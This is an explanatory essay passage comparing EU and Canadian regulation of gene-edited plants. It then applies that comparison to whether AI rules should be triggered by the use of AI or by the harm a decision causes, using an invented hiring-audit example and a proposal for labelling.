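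In June 2026, the EU moved closer to Canada's approach to edited plants. The European Commission says the new regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026, but the old rules will cover edited plants until it starts to apply on 17 July 2028. According to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026), edited plants will then fall into two categories. Category 1 plants, which have limited changes that conventional breeding could have produced, will be exempt from most of the old rules. Category 2 plants will still need a risk assessment, authorization and labels, and member states may ban farmers from growing them.

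| Plant | Canada | EU from July 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Small edit that breeding could have produced, no risky trait | No authorization to grow it | Category 1 |
| Edited to tolerate a herbicide | Authorization | Category 2 |
| Conventionally bred to tolerate a herbicide | Authorization | Outside the rules on modified plants |
| Contains DNA from an unrelated species | Authorization | Old rules on modified plants |

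EUbusiness' *Euro-Parliament gives final go-ahead to new GMO techniques for plants* (2026) describes the reform as a shift towards judging plants by their final genetic make-up. The shift is only partial, because the law still restricts some plants based on their origin. Sellers must label category 1 seed, and organic farmers may not use it, even though a conventionally bred plant with the same genes would face neither restriction.

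That difference may be a reasonable compromise. It lets most farmers grow edited crops while shoppers who object to editing can buy organic food. Canada relies more on voluntary disclosure. Developers may tell the health ministry about edited foods that need no review, and the ministry publishes a list of them (FDLI, 2022). Agriculture and Agri-Food Canada's *Chair's Report to the Minister on the Industry-Government Technical Committee*, which covers a committee concerned with transparency about how breeders develop seed, records that Canadian organic associations still worried about the effect of the 2023 guidance. When the law stops tracking the process, people who care about it lose information and may trust regulators less as a result.

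Product-based rules make it cheaper to develop low-risk plants, and large seed companies had long wanted the EU to adopt them. But changing the rules has not ended the dispute. AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) reports that campaigners see the reform as disguised deregulation, and GMWatch's *Review 606*, published by a group opposed to modified crops, describes continuing battles in the EU and Britain in October 2026. Comparing Canada with the EU can't reliably show which kind of rule earns more trust, since they also differ in farming, history of food scares and much else.

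### Rules triggered by AI and rules triggered by harm

Rules on AI can depend on how a decision is made or on how much harm it causes. The EU's restriction on solely automated decisions is the first kind, whereas a rule of the second kind would cover any person or machine whose decisions had bad enough results.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 employers use AI to choose between job applicants, and the other 800 rely on people. In this invented example, 20 of the employers that use AI discriminate illegally, as do 40 of the others, and a regulator can afford 200 audits.

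| Who the regulator audits | Cases found |
|---|---|
| 200 employers at random | About 12 |
| The 200 employers that use AI | 20 |
| 200 employers with suspicious hiring figures, a fifth of which discriminate | 40 |

Employers that use AI discriminate twice as often in this example, so AI use is a fair warning sign however people feel about machines, and auditing these employers is better than auditing at random. But two thirds of the discrimination cases involve employers that don't use AI, and a rule that applied only to AI users would miss them. It would also give employers a reason to return to human recruiters, even where the software was fairer.

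Rules triggered by harm also have a serious weakness, because they take effect only after the harm is done. Suspicious hiring figures, for example, appear only after employers have rejected people unfairly. Some harms, such as an accident with AI-controlled nuclear weapons, are too severe to wait for. In such cases, a government can follow Canada's example and list the dangerous traits in advance, such as the ability to launch a weapon or shut down a power grid, and require approval for any system that has them.

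AI can also create risks that human decision-makers do not. A faulty model can repeat the same mistake in every office that uses it, whereas individual officials make different mistakes, some of which cancel out. A rule that applies only to AI makes sense when it addresses a difference like this. To check whether a rule does so, lawmakers could ask whether they would still want it if AI seemed natural to everyone.

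For people who simply prefer a human, a government could do what it does for organic food, which is labelled so that people can choose it. A hospital could tell patients when AI reads their scans and let them ask for a radiologist instead, perhaps with a longer wait. This would respect the preference without imposing it on other patients. It would not work for decisions that a whole community shares, such as which bridge a council repairs first, because some residents cannot have a human planner while their neighbours have an AI one. Residents would have to vote on which to use, preferably after hearing how many mistakes each kind of planner makes.
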